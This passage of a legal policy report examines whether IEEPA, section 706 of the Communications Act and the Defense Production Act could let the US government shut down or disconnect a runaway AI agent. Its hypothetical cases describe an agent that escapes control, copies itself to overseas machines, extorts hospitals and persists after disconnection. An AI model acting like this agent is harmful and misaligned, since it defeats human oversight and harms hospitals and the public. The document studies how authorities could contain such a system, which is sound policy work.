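In Variant A, the hard case, an American developer refuses to turn off an agent that runs on the developer's own servers. If the servers are in Texas, the threat seems to come from Texas, and the property belongs to an American company. Government lawyers would look for a foreign element and find several candidates. A large AI company has foreign customers and investors and often uses data centers abroad, and the agent probably has foreign victims. But none of these clearly satisfies both requirements.

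A foreign customer, such as a German firm that pays for access to the developer's models, has a contract and perhaps some data on the developer's machines. The Treasury's sanctions regulations define an "interest" in property as one of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect, so the government could claim that the firm has an interest in the service. A claim that the firm has an interest in the servers where the agent runs would be weak. The firm's subscription also has no bearing on where the threat comes from.

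Foreign investment gives the government a better argument that IEEPA covers an AI company's property. The Japanese company SoftBank, for example, is among OpenAI's largest investors. Shareholders do not normally own a company's assets, but courts have been willing to look behind legal ownership in IEEPA cases. After September 11, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, while it investigated suspected links to terrorism. The charity argued that the statute did not cover an American corporation's assets. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed, holding that the statute can apply when foreigners have a beneficial interest in property, meaning they stand to benefit from it, even if an American corporation holds legal title. The government could argue that foreign shareholders have such an interest in an AI company's assets.

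This precedent has limits. The charity raised money to spend on foreigners, whereas an AI company uses its servers for its own business, and its shareholders benefit only through the value of their stock. If having foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would cover the property of practically every large corporation in the United States. Having foreign investors also doesn't satisfy the source requirement, unless those investors are somehow behind the agent's behavior.

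Foreign victims provide the weakest basis for invoking IEEPA, because section 1701 requires the threat to have a source abroad. An agent in Texas that attacks hospitals in Canada may well threaten American foreign policy, which is one of the interests the section protects, but the source of that threat is in the United States.

The case for using IEEPA is stronger if the agent has copied itself to machines overseas and is attacking American hospitals from there, because a substantial part of the threat then has its source outside the United States. The President could declare an emergency and forbid Americans to supply the foreign hosts. But the developer's machines in Texas would still be American property, so the property requirement would still be an obstacle to ordering them turned off.

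So the government would have to combine arguments, using the foreign copies to satisfy the source requirement and the foreign investors to satisfy the property requirement. This case has some merit, because Presidents have stretched the source requirement before and their orders stayed in force for years. When the main export control law lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an IEEPA emergency to keep the controls in place, arguing that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was the threat. A President could now describe the threat as foreign access to the runaway model. But this would most naturally support an order to cut off foreign users, which would not stop the agent in Texas.

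Courts have usually been reluctant to second-guess a President's finding that an emergency exists. They have been more willing to interpret the words that define the President's power, and judges can interpret the requirement that a foreigner have an interest in the property without knowing anything about AI. A court would probably reject an order to stop a purely domestic system, though it might take a while to do so.

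### Model weights and the exceptions for information

IEEPA's exceptions can still bar an order that satisfies both requirements. The President may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that do not involve a transfer of anything of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials." Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988 to cover things like books and films, and in 1994 extended it to any format or medium of transmission, with CD-ROMs among the new examples.

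A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file that somebody can send across a border. Bullock and colleagues consider it uncertain whether either exception covers sending weights abroad. The arguments for an exception are that weights are information in the everyday sense, the list of examples is open-ended, and Congress deliberately made the format irrelevant. However, everything on the list is something that a person can read, watch or listen to. Bullock and colleagues similarly observe, in discussing the First Amendment's protection of some computer code as speech, that weights are instructions to a computer that no human can read.

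The export exception also does not cover material whose export the government controls on certain security grounds. The 1994 text identifies those controls by citing two sections of a law that Congress repealed in 2018, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. A company and the government could dispute whether the replacement law counts.

The question matters little for most stop orders, because the exception protects importing and exporting, and an order to stop running a model in Virginia forbids neither. It would matter if an order stopped a developer from sending weights to a foreign host, or a foreign operator from loading them onto an American one. It would matter most if millions of people used the system to exchange messages or get information, as the TikTok cases show.

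In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The foreign element was strong, since Chinese companies owned both apps. The Commerce Department then issued rules that forbade American companies to distribute the apps, host their data or carry their traffic. These rules were effectively stop orders, addressed largely to third parties.

The courts blocked the rules anyway. In September 2020 Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended the ban on new TikTok downloads. He found that it would probably restrict personal communications and informational materials indirectly, which the statute forbids, although the government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. At the end of October, a judge in Pennsylvania suspended the wider rules, including the ban on hosting, after three people who made videos for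 the app sued. Nichols also suspended the wider rules in December. A judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat rules on First Amendment grounds, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. When Congress later wanted TikTok sold or shut out of the American market, it passed a statute specifically for that purpose, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

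The Commerce Department had more success with antivirus software. In June 2024 it used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus products in the United States, and the ban took effect. Even this ban did not require customers to stop running the copies they already had.

The agent in the test case breaks into computers and demands money. Very little of this looks like a protected exchange of information, and a judge would distinguish the agent from a video app. But if the runaway system were also a popular chatbot and could be stopped only by shutting down the whole service, its users could bring much the same case that TikTok's users did. A narrower order covering only the agent's own accounts and machines would be much more likely to survive a court challenge, if such an order were technically possible.

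### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

The decisions against the TikTok and WeChat orders of 2020 all came from lower courts. The most important judgment on IEEPA came on February 20, 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources* that the statute does not let the President impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then taxed imports from nearly every country, relying on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

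Six justices agreed that the word "regulate" in IEEPA does not include taxing. They reasoned that Congress mentions duties or tariffs when it means to grant a tariff power, and IEEPA mentions neither. The nine verbs in section 1702 each describe something a President might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", such as blocking imports or prohibiting transactions, and raising revenue differs in kind from these actions. The majority expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

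Much of this supports a stop order. The government lost because IEEPA's list of powers did not include the one it wanted, but the list does include the power to prohibit the use of property. Ordering a Virginia host to cut off a foreign operator would be an ordinary use of IEEPA, of the kind the Court gave as an example.

The majority also rejected the government's argument that because IEEPA allows a complete ban on imports, it must also allow the milder measure of taxing them. The Court replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban. This reasoning would limit a similar argument that the government might like to make in an AI emergency. The power to forbid an AI company's dealings with foreigners would not automatically include the power to make it install a government monitor or pay for a cleanup, because each command would have to fit one of the verbs in IEEPA.

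The chief justice also relied on the major questions doctrine, in an argument that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a phrase that could be read to provide it. Judges consider how large the claimed power is, whether anyone has found it in the statute before, and whether Congress would plausibly have granted it in passing. The Court used this reasoning in 2022 to reject a vaccine-or-test requirement covering 84 million workers, which the government had based on a workplace safety law. In 2023 it rejected the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, which the government had based on a power to "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

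Roberts saw no reason to relax the doctrine for emergency statutes. He quoted Justice Jackson's warning in the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." No President had read IEEPA to authorize tariffs in nearly fifty years, which also counted against them. Nor has any President read it to authorize an order to shut down an American company's computers because its software has escaped control.

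Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, so it is not a binding majority holding. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have upheld them. Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs.

None of the three groups' reasoning would much help a government trying to stop a system built in the United States. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would want clear statutory language, and "any interest" of a foreign national is a weak basis for controlling an American company in Texas. Kagan's group would look at IEEPA's context, which is entirely foreign commerce and foreign threats. Even the dissenters' exception for foreign affairs would be awkward to apply to a dispute between the federal government and an American firm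 about machines in the United States.

How far the doctrine applies would depend on how much power the government claimed. The tariffs involved trillions of dollars, and Roberts stressed that the President could set them at any level, on any product, for any length of time. An order to switch off one agent at one host for a month would be far smaller, and a judge might never reach the doctrine. A judge might be more likely to apply it to an order shutting down a leading company's main model. Even a modest order might be vulnerable if it rested on a broad legal theory, because reading IEEPA to cover every company with foreign shareholders would give the President a say in most of the economy. Government lawyers would be safer arguing from the facts of the one agent and its foreign connections.

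The doctrine is a bigger obstacle to using IEEPA for anything permanent. Before the tariff ruling, Bullock and colleagues suggested that the government might use IEEPA to build a partial licensing system, for example by requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling AI services abroad. They considered this possible only if courts resolved the uncertainties about information in the government's favor. After *Learning Resources*, the idea looks even riskier, because it would use a sanctions law to regulate an industry permanently, a power no President has claimed under IEEPA.

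Litigation may move too slowly to affect the outcome, or fast enough to block the order before it works. President Trump announced the first of the tariffs in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them that year, but the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court decided the case in 2026. TikTok, by contrast, got its first injunction within days of asking, hours before the download ban would have begun. A judge considering an injunction must also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. In the TikTok case, the government could point only to a future danger from China. If hospitals were already losing their records, a judge might well leave the stop order in place while the lawyers argued about foreign shareholders.

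## Section 706 of the Communications Act: closing stations and cutting networks

The government could try to cut a runaway agent off from the internet instead of switching it off. Of any statute, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the law that created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), comes closest to authorizing this. Lawyers also call it section 606, its number in the U.S. Code (47 U.S.C. 606). Unlike IEEPA, it requires no foreign element, so in principle it could apply to an American developer with servers in Texas. It also expressly lets the President close communications facilities. But Congress wrote it for radio stations and telegraph wires, and the part that is easiest to activate fits a data center worst.

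### Three powers with three triggers

The text on GovInfo gives the President three main powers over communications:

- Priority, under subsection (a). While the United States is engaged in a war, the President may order carriers, such as telephone companies, to give essential communications priority over others.
- Radio, under subsection (c). The President must first proclaim a war or the threat of one, a public disaster, or some other national emergency. (Preserving American neutrality in someone else's war is also a ground.) He may then suspend or amend the FCC's rules for radio stations and other emitting devices. He may also close stations and certain devices, remove their equipment, or let a federal department take them over.
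- Wires, under subsection (d). The President may do the same to any "facility or station for wire communication", but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States.

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act can therefore activate the President's powers under subsection (c), but not those under (d). To use either set of powers, the President must consider the action necessary for national security or defense.

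Section 706 doesn't require a governor's request or an agency hearing, so an order could go out within hours. An executive order already delegates the section's powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who could use them once the President had made the proclamation. Michael Kratsios held that post when officials briefed him on the Hugging Face intrusion.

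An order under subsection (c) can last as long as the President sees fit. An order under (d) must end within six months after the war or threat is over, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot normally bind the executive without giving the President a chance to veto, so such a resolution may not have legal force.

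If the government takes over a station or facility, it must pay just compensation. The President sets the amount, and an owner who rejects it receives 75 percent of that amount and can sue for more. The statute provides compensation only for "use or control", so a host whose building the government only closed might have to rely on the Constitution's rule against taking private property without compensation. Subsection (a) exempts carriers from liability for obeying a priority order. Subsections (c) and (d) contain no such protection, so a network company's lawyers would worry more about an order under them than about an IEEPA order.

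The penalties are weak. A person who willfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison and a fine of $1,000, and a company faces a fine of $5,000. Federal sentencing law probably raises the company's maximum to $200,000, which is still very little for a leading AI developer. Someone who disobeys in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for 20 years, but a developer who sincerely thought the government was overreacting would not have that intent.

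### How presidents have used it

The President's power over radio is older than the Communications Act. Under the Radio Act of 1912, licenses let the President close or seize a station "in time of war or public peril or disaster", the communications scholar Matthew Conaty writes in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2025), published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. President Wilson used that law in the First World War to put all the country's radio stations under the Navy, the law professor David Opderbeck writes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013). A separate congressional resolution let Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph companies too.

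Congress carried the radio power into the 1934 Act and added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor.

On December 10, 1941, President Roosevelt issued wartime regulations under section 606(c) in Executive Order 8964, which covered the use and control of radio stations and the priority of communications. The order stayed in force until February 1947, when President Truman revoked it, citing section 606 as part of his authority. It does not prove that the government closed many stations under the statute, but it is hard to reconcile with Bullock and colleagues' statement that section 606(c) has never been used. No President has used it against a computer. Conaty was closer to the record in a 2025 interview with GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, when he spoke of a few sporadic uses since the First World War. He was discussing the priority power, but the description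 fits the whole section. During the Cold War, the section survived mainly in plans for keeping the government running after a Soviet nuclear attack, and recent administrations have kept it in their emergency plans.

### Is a server a navigational aid?

Government lawyers would like to use subsection (c), because an ordinary national emergency is enough to activate it. To close a server under it, they would have to show that the server emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

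Computers easily meet the first half of the definition, because every running computer gives off faint radio waves, many of them within the statutory range. Bullock and colleagues think the definition technically covers many of the computers that run AI systems, since they emit in that range and can serve as navigational aids. They doubt that it covers servers that send and receive data through optical fiber, and they say it is unclear whether courts would apply the section to AI at all. The fiber problem is serious because large data centers connect to the outside world mostly by fiber, and the light in a fiber has a frequency nearly 2,000 times the statutory maximum.

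A server may not count, even technically, as a device under section 706. It can help someone navigate, by running a map service, for example, but the 1951 hearings show that Congress was concerned with signals that enemy bombers and missiles might home in on. *Building Cyber Walls* (2021), which Laura West wrote while a lawyer at U.S. Cyber Command, describes those hearings. The Defense Department, citing that danger during the Korean War, asked for power over "devices" as well as stations. Senator Magnuson worried about television sets. David Smith, who represented the manufacturers, warned that without some limit the wording could cover electric razors and oil heaters. He said that such everyday devices could be detected at a few hundred feet at most, and Congress added the five-mile limit to exclude them.

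The stray radio waves from a server are much more like those from an electric razor than those from a radio beacon. A judge who refused to consider the hearings would probably reach the same result just by asking what counted as a navigational aid in 1951.

The navigation requirement does not apply to a "station for radio communication", so the President could close cell towers and satellite ground stations in an ordinary emergency. Closing them would have little effect on an agent that communicates through fiber, but it would greatly disrupt communications for the public. West reports that about 75 percent of Americans connected to the internet by mobile service in 2017.

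The President might instead try to use the power to amend FCC rules, which covers every emitting device, whether or not it aids navigation. The FCC already limits the radio noise that computers may produce, and the President could try to tighten that limit until no AI server complied. But subsection (g) forbids any rule change that the FCC could not lawfully make itself, and a judge would easily recognize a noise limit designed to stop software as a pretext.

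The history of the wire power also counts against reading subsection (c) broadly. Congress added subsection (d) in 1942 to cover wires, and set a narrower condition for using it: a war or threat of war. If the President could close a wired data center under (c), that condition would mean very little.

### Is a data center a facility for wire communication?

Subsection (d) fits better because it covers wire communication. The Communications Act defines this as sending signals "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", along with the facilities and services incidental to sending them. Optical fiber is a cable, so the definition seems to cover an internet provider's lines and switching centers.

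Section 706 clearly covers only part of a data center. The routers and incoming cables exist to carry signals, but the servers mostly compute. A telephone exchange is a facility for wire communication, but a server running an AI agent is arguably more like an office whose staff use the telephone all day, which is not such a facility. The government could answer that the definition of wire communication includes "services", and that an agent attacking hospitals online is constantly sending messages.

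Whether subsection (d) lets the President stop an AI agent depends on how much of a data center counts as a wire facility. If the whole data center counts, he can close it, have its equipment removed, or put it under the control of a federal department, which can turn off the machines. If only the network equipment counts, he can disconnect the agent from the network but can't stop it from running.

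West argues that section 706 does not cover the internet because the internet falls outside the Communications Act. The argument relies on a series of decisions in which the FCC distinguished basic transmission, which it regulated, from services that process information, which it mostly left alone. Congress kept the distinction in 1996. West's conclusion probably goes too far. The distinction helps decide whether an internet company is a common carrier, which matters a good deal for the priority power in subsection (a), but subsection (d) is about facilities, and information services still travel over wires. West has a better argument from the drafting of the radio power in 1934, when Congress left out the word "systems" because it seemed to let the President shut down entire telephone and radio systems.

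Opderbeck had the opposite worry and warned that supporters of net neutrality might be accidentally giving the President emergency powers over the internet. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not interfere with the services and content on its network, and the FCC was then claiming authority over providers to impose it. The FCC has since changed its classification of broadband several times. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati rejected its latest attempt to treat broadband providers as common carriers.

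That court relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and to find the best reading themselves. Judges may still give some weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently for a long time. But an FCC notice declaring data centers to be wire facilities would carry little weight if the agency issued it in the middle of an AI emergency.

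Even when Section 706 is read as Congress understood it in 1934 or 1942, its general words can cover inventions that nobody foresaw, as long as the inventions fit those words. Fiber-optic cables fit fairly easily, but AI servers might not. The major questions doctrine would also be an obstacle, though a smaller one for an order to close the lines into one building than for one to close a large cloud company.

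### Can a runaway agent be a threat of war?

Subsection (d) applies only in "a state or threat of war", a phrase the Act does not define. West thinks most cyberattacks will fall short of it. An agent that extorts money from American hospitals, as in the test case, may do as much damage as an enemy, but there is no enemy government to go to war with.

The argument that there is a threat of war is much stronger if the agent attacks another country. Suppose an agent in Texas breaks into Russian military networks, and the Russian government assumes that Washington sent it. The President could then truthfully proclaim a threat of war, even though nobody had planned a war. He would also have a reasonable case if a hostile government were running the agent, at least until that government lost control of it.

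Older decisions suggest that judges would not examine such a proclamation closely. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), a case about the wartime takeover of the telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that the courts could not review a claim that the President had abused a power he possessed. Conaty also cites *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, a Cold War case in which the court pointed to "the increasing menace of the forces of communist aggression" when it upheld a reassignment of radio bands made without the usual public notice.

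More recent cases are less favorable to the government. In 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against members of a Venezuelan gang whose activities he described as an invasion. A federal judge in Texas ruled in May that the activities did not meet the law's terms, and the government appealed. A judge could treat section 706 the same way, accepting the President's account of the agent but holding that it did not amount to a threat of war. However, the carriers might have disconnected the data center days before such a ruling.

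### The "internet kill switch" debate

Policymakers debated much of this between 2009 and 2012, when their concern was foreign hackers. In April 2009 Senators Rockefeller and Snowe introduced a bill that would have let the President declare a cybersecurity emergency and order a shutdown of internet traffic to and from compromised critical infrastructure. The bill set no time limit and did not provide for court review, as Opderbeck notes in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012). Critics called it an internet kill switch, a name also applied to the proposals that followed.

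Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper proposed a milder version in June 2010. Their bill required emergency measures to be the least disruptive feasible and to expire after 30 days unless the President extended them. The Obama administration was not sure it needed the bill. Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that month that section 706 and other laws "already address Presidential emergency authorities", as quoted by Lawfare, a national security law website. He asked Congress to work with the administration on adjusting the 1934 Act instead of passing an overlapping law. In the quoted statement, Reitinger did not specify a subsection or what would trigger the powers, so it is weak evidence for the later common claim that the President can already switch off the internet.

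Lieberman's committee went further, writing in its report that section 706 lets the President take over wire communications and "shut a network down". It was less sure that he could order anything smaller, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. It presented the bill as a way to fill that gap. An AI developer is also outside the communications sector, so the committee's doubt about such companies applies to Variant A.

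None of this is strong evidence of what section 706 means. The committee was interpreting words an earlier Congress wrote in 1942, and the passage left out the requirement of a war or threat of war. West adds that nobody in the executive branch seems to have listed the Communications Act as a source of authority over cyberspace until a White House policy review in 2009.

In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off internet access during the protests against President Mubarak, which gave American critics of the bill an example of what they feared. Karson Thompson's law review article on the American debate was titled *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011). In February the three senators introduced the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, which stated that no federal official had the authority to shut down the internet, under section 706 or otherwise. The bill also contained a finding that the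 country had so many providers that a shutdown was technically impossible. Opderbeck mocked the senators for assuring the public that the President had no authority to do something they considered impossible.

That bill failed as well. Lieberman left the emergency power out of his 2012 bill. He said he and his colleagues had also considered limiting the President's existing powers under the 1934 Act, but dropped the idea because people misunderstood it so badly that it endangered the rest of the bill. The campaign against a kill switch therefore helped keep the 1934 Act unchanged.

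### What disconnection would achieve

Suppose the President proclaims a threat of war, the courts accept the proclamation, and carriers cut the lines to the data center where the agent is running. The agent can no longer use those lines to attack hospitals, collect payments or copy itself to other sites. Nearly all the harm in the test case travels over the network, so cutting the lines would be a real success even though the program kept running.

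Disconnecting the site would also be only a temporary measure. The agent could go on damaging other customers' machines inside the building if the internal network stayed up, and it could resume its attacks if somebody reconnected the site too soon. Disconnection would not affect copies that had already left the site. Engineers would have to reach the machines and shut the agent down before the order ended, and section 706 gives them no clear right to do so unless the servers themselves count as part of a wire facility.

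In Variant A, a big advantage of disconnection is that the developer does not have to cooperate. The order can go to the carriers that serve the developer's data center, and those carriers have no particular reason to defend the agent. A developer with its own fiber lines would be harder to bypass.

Probably nobody can switch off the whole American internet. West counts more than 2,500 internet providers in the United States, though about a dozen handle most of the traffic. The Belfer Center's *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'* cites an assessment by the network research firm Dyn that the country would probably be "extremely resistant to Internet disconnection". The number of providers matters much less in Variant B, because a single data center has a limited number of cables and the host knows which companies own them. The government would need most of the country's providers only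 if the agent had spread to thousands of home and office computers, and then it would be asking them to disconnect the people whose computers were hijacked.

Cutting the lines of even a single data center to stop the agent would disconnect every other tenant, possibly including a hospital that keeps its patient records there and is trying to recover from the agent's attack. Blocking only the agent's traffic would avoid this, but subsection (d) refers to closing facilities, and the Senate committee doubted in 2010 that the President could order a narrower measure. The Supreme Court's tariff decision strengthens that doubt slightly, because the majority refused to assume that the power to ban imports includes the power to tax them. The government could reply that blocking some of the traffic is a partial closing, which is a better argument than it had for tariffs because blocking and closing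 differ only in degree.

Section 706 covers only facilities within American jurisdiction, so it would not reach the machines in Variant C, which are abroad. The President could in theory close the stations where undersea cables reach the coast. That would cut Americans off from most of the world to keep out one agent, and it would not stop copies already running inside the country.

### Civil liberties and the case for a narrower power

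Most people who write about section 706 fear that a President will use it to silence opponents. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) lists subsection (c) among the emergency powers it calls particularly alarming. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* raises the possibility that a President could interfere with the networks during an election campaign. Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC member, gave a similar warning about the wire power in a speech covered in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

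Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, was once skeptical of such fears, partly because he thought the law too ambiguous to support a shutdown. Four years later he wrote on Lawfare that he might have been too optimistic.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticizes the section for granting broad power with no congressional oversight. This is exaggerated for subsection (c), because Congress can at least vote to end a national emergency. It is closer to the truth for subsection (d), where the National Emergencies Act probably does not apply because (d) depends on war and does not mention a national emergency. Congress would then have only the concurrent resolution, which may be invalid.

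On the other side of the argument, malicious code can spread much faster than Congress or the courts can act. West cites NotPetya, Russia's 2017 attack on Ukraine, which reached at least 130 countries and cost about $10 billion. She points out that Britain, a democracy, has a law that lets the government suspend internet services in an emergency. The law limits a declared emergency to 30 days and gives people a way to seek redress if officials abuse the power. When she wrote, no British government had used it.

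However, West wants Congress to change section 706. She thinks officials would lose time arguing about what it means, and proposes replacing the uncertainty with a power to quarantine particular computers and networks. Opderbeck also wants Congress to define and limit the President's powers according to the kind of measure and the part of the network it affects. Conaty's proposals concern the priority power but would suit the section's other powers equally well. He would define "war" by reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into combat. He would also forbid the President to use the section for censorship and give affected companies a fast route to the federal appeals court in Washington.

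Such a law could serve both camps better than the present text. Section 706 now lets the President close the nation's cell towers in an emergency unrelated to war, but disconnect a data center only when there is at least a threat of war. Repealing the section would protect political speech, but it would also remove the one federal statute that expressly lets the President close a communications network.

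## The Defense Production Act: orders to supply, allocate or stop work

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, so that President Truman could get steel, aluminum and tanks from private factories. Title I of the Act lets the President tell companies whose orders to fill first and where their goods and capacity must go. The President can use it without the foreign element that IEEPA requires or the war or threat of war that the wire power in section 706 requires. Title I can also bind almost any American business, including an AI developer or a data-center company. But Congress wrote the Act to keep machines running, which is a difficulty for officials who want to turn them off to stop a runaway agent.

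### Whether Title I is in force

Most of the Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed on September 30, 2025. A law passed that November revived them until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defense law then extended them to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding bill, moves that date to December 11, 2026. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the President signed it at the beginning of September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Title I is therefore in force until December 11.

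The Act could easily lapse again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two gaps in the past forty years, including one from October 1990 to August 1991 that spanned the Gulf War. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a gap. If an AI agent escaped during a lapse, the President could not use Title I against it. A few sections of the Act never expire, including the one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order.

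Congress is also considering a longer renewal with changes. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) on February 25, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0. The bill would keep the Defense Production Act in force until September 30, 2031. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

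In June, Davidson also proposed adding his text to the annual defense bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House has passed its defense bill, but the Senate's has stalled. A July vote to start debate failed, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In mid-November, after the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

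H.R. 7688 would tighten Title I somewhat. The President could issue an order only when he considers it "necessary" to promote the national defense, rather than "necessary or appropriate" as now. The maximum fine for disobedience would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Most importantly, the bill would tie Title I to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition for using Title I at all. But the requirement appears in section 101(b), which limits only the President's control over how a material reaches the civilian market, so government lawyers could argue that narrower orders would still need no declaration. The difference is small for a runaway agent, since the President can declare a national emergency within hours. The bill's changes to Title I include no power to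 stop a dangerous product or service.

### What counts as national defense

The President can issue an order under Title I after judging that it would promote the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense begins with military and energy production, and Congress has widened it over the years to include homeland security, emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital to the country that losing them would have a debilitating impact on national security, which here includes the economy and public health.

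The government would do best to rely on infrastructure protection, since the agent in the test case attacks utilities and hospital systems. Homeland security is a weaker basis because the Act describes it in terms of preventing and recovering from terrorist attacks, and a runaway agent may have no terrorist behind it. If the agent had attacked only a company like Hugging Face, the government would have to explain why the whole country depended on that company.

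A judge would probably accept the President's view on this point. The procedure is also fairly quick. Under a 2012 executive order, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether most civilian programs promote the national defense, and the Commerce Department handles priorities and allocations for most industrial goods and services. If both departments agreed, they could finish the paperwork in a day. No governor has to request action, and under present law the President does not have to declare an emergency first.

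### Priority orders and allocation orders

Title I contains two main powers, both in section 101(a). The first lets the government issue a priority order, also called a rated order, which makes a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of other customers' work. Those customers have to wait only if the company doesn't have enough capacity for everyone.

Priority orders are routine in defense procurement. They cover software and computing services as well as weapons, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. He writes that a priority order to an AI company would give the government the same product everyone else gets, only sooner.

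The second, broader power lets the President decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks the national defense calls for. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production.

The Commerce Department's rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for government orders. An allotment limits how much of something a company may use for a particular purpose. A directive requires a company to do something or refrain from doing it. For example, it can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. A data center is a facility under the Act, because the definition covers buildings of almost every kind and the services connected with using them.

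Allocation orders have been rare since the Korean War, but Rozenshtein points out that both the Trump and Biden administrations used the power in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. In April 2020, for example, FEMA used it to forbid exporters to ship certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. The claim, sometimes made, that the government has not used the power since the Cold War is therefore not quite right. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, whom Rozenshtein cites, says more cautiously that the government has barely used it since Korea. Modern courts have had few chances to decide how far the power goes.

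Section 101(b) bars the President from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. An order rationing AI chips among all the country's cloud companies would need these findings, but an order about one customer at one data center probably would not, because it would not control the general distribution of any material.

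### When a company may refuse

Companies can turn down some priority orders placed under Title I. Under the Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR 700.13), a company must refuse an order that it cannot fill by the date requested, and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also refuse in several other cases. The two that matter for AI are when the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" and when the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

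The Commerce Department can override these optional grounds, which apply only to priority orders. A company that receives an allocation order must comply with it, but can ask the department for relief if it thinks the order is unreasonable.

A company ordinarily has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a priority order, depending on the order's rating. For an emergency preparedness order, it can have as little as six hours, which would be fast enough to help against a runaway AI agent.

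Willfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Federal sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, as it does under section 706. The government can also ask a court for an injunction under the Act. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt, and judges can increase contempt fines daily until the defendant complies.

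For a cooperative company, the liability shield matters more than the penalties. The company is not liable for damages for anything it does or fails to do as a result of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this protection to the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the government wanted military work for the Vietnam War done first. A host that cut off a customer to comply with a Title I order would want the same protection, which most of section 706 lacks.

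### The case that Title I can command a stop

The simplest argument is that allocating a limited supply means deciding who goes without. If the President can allocate a host's computing capacity to hospitals, he can deny it to the agent's operator, and the agent then stops because it has no machine to run on.

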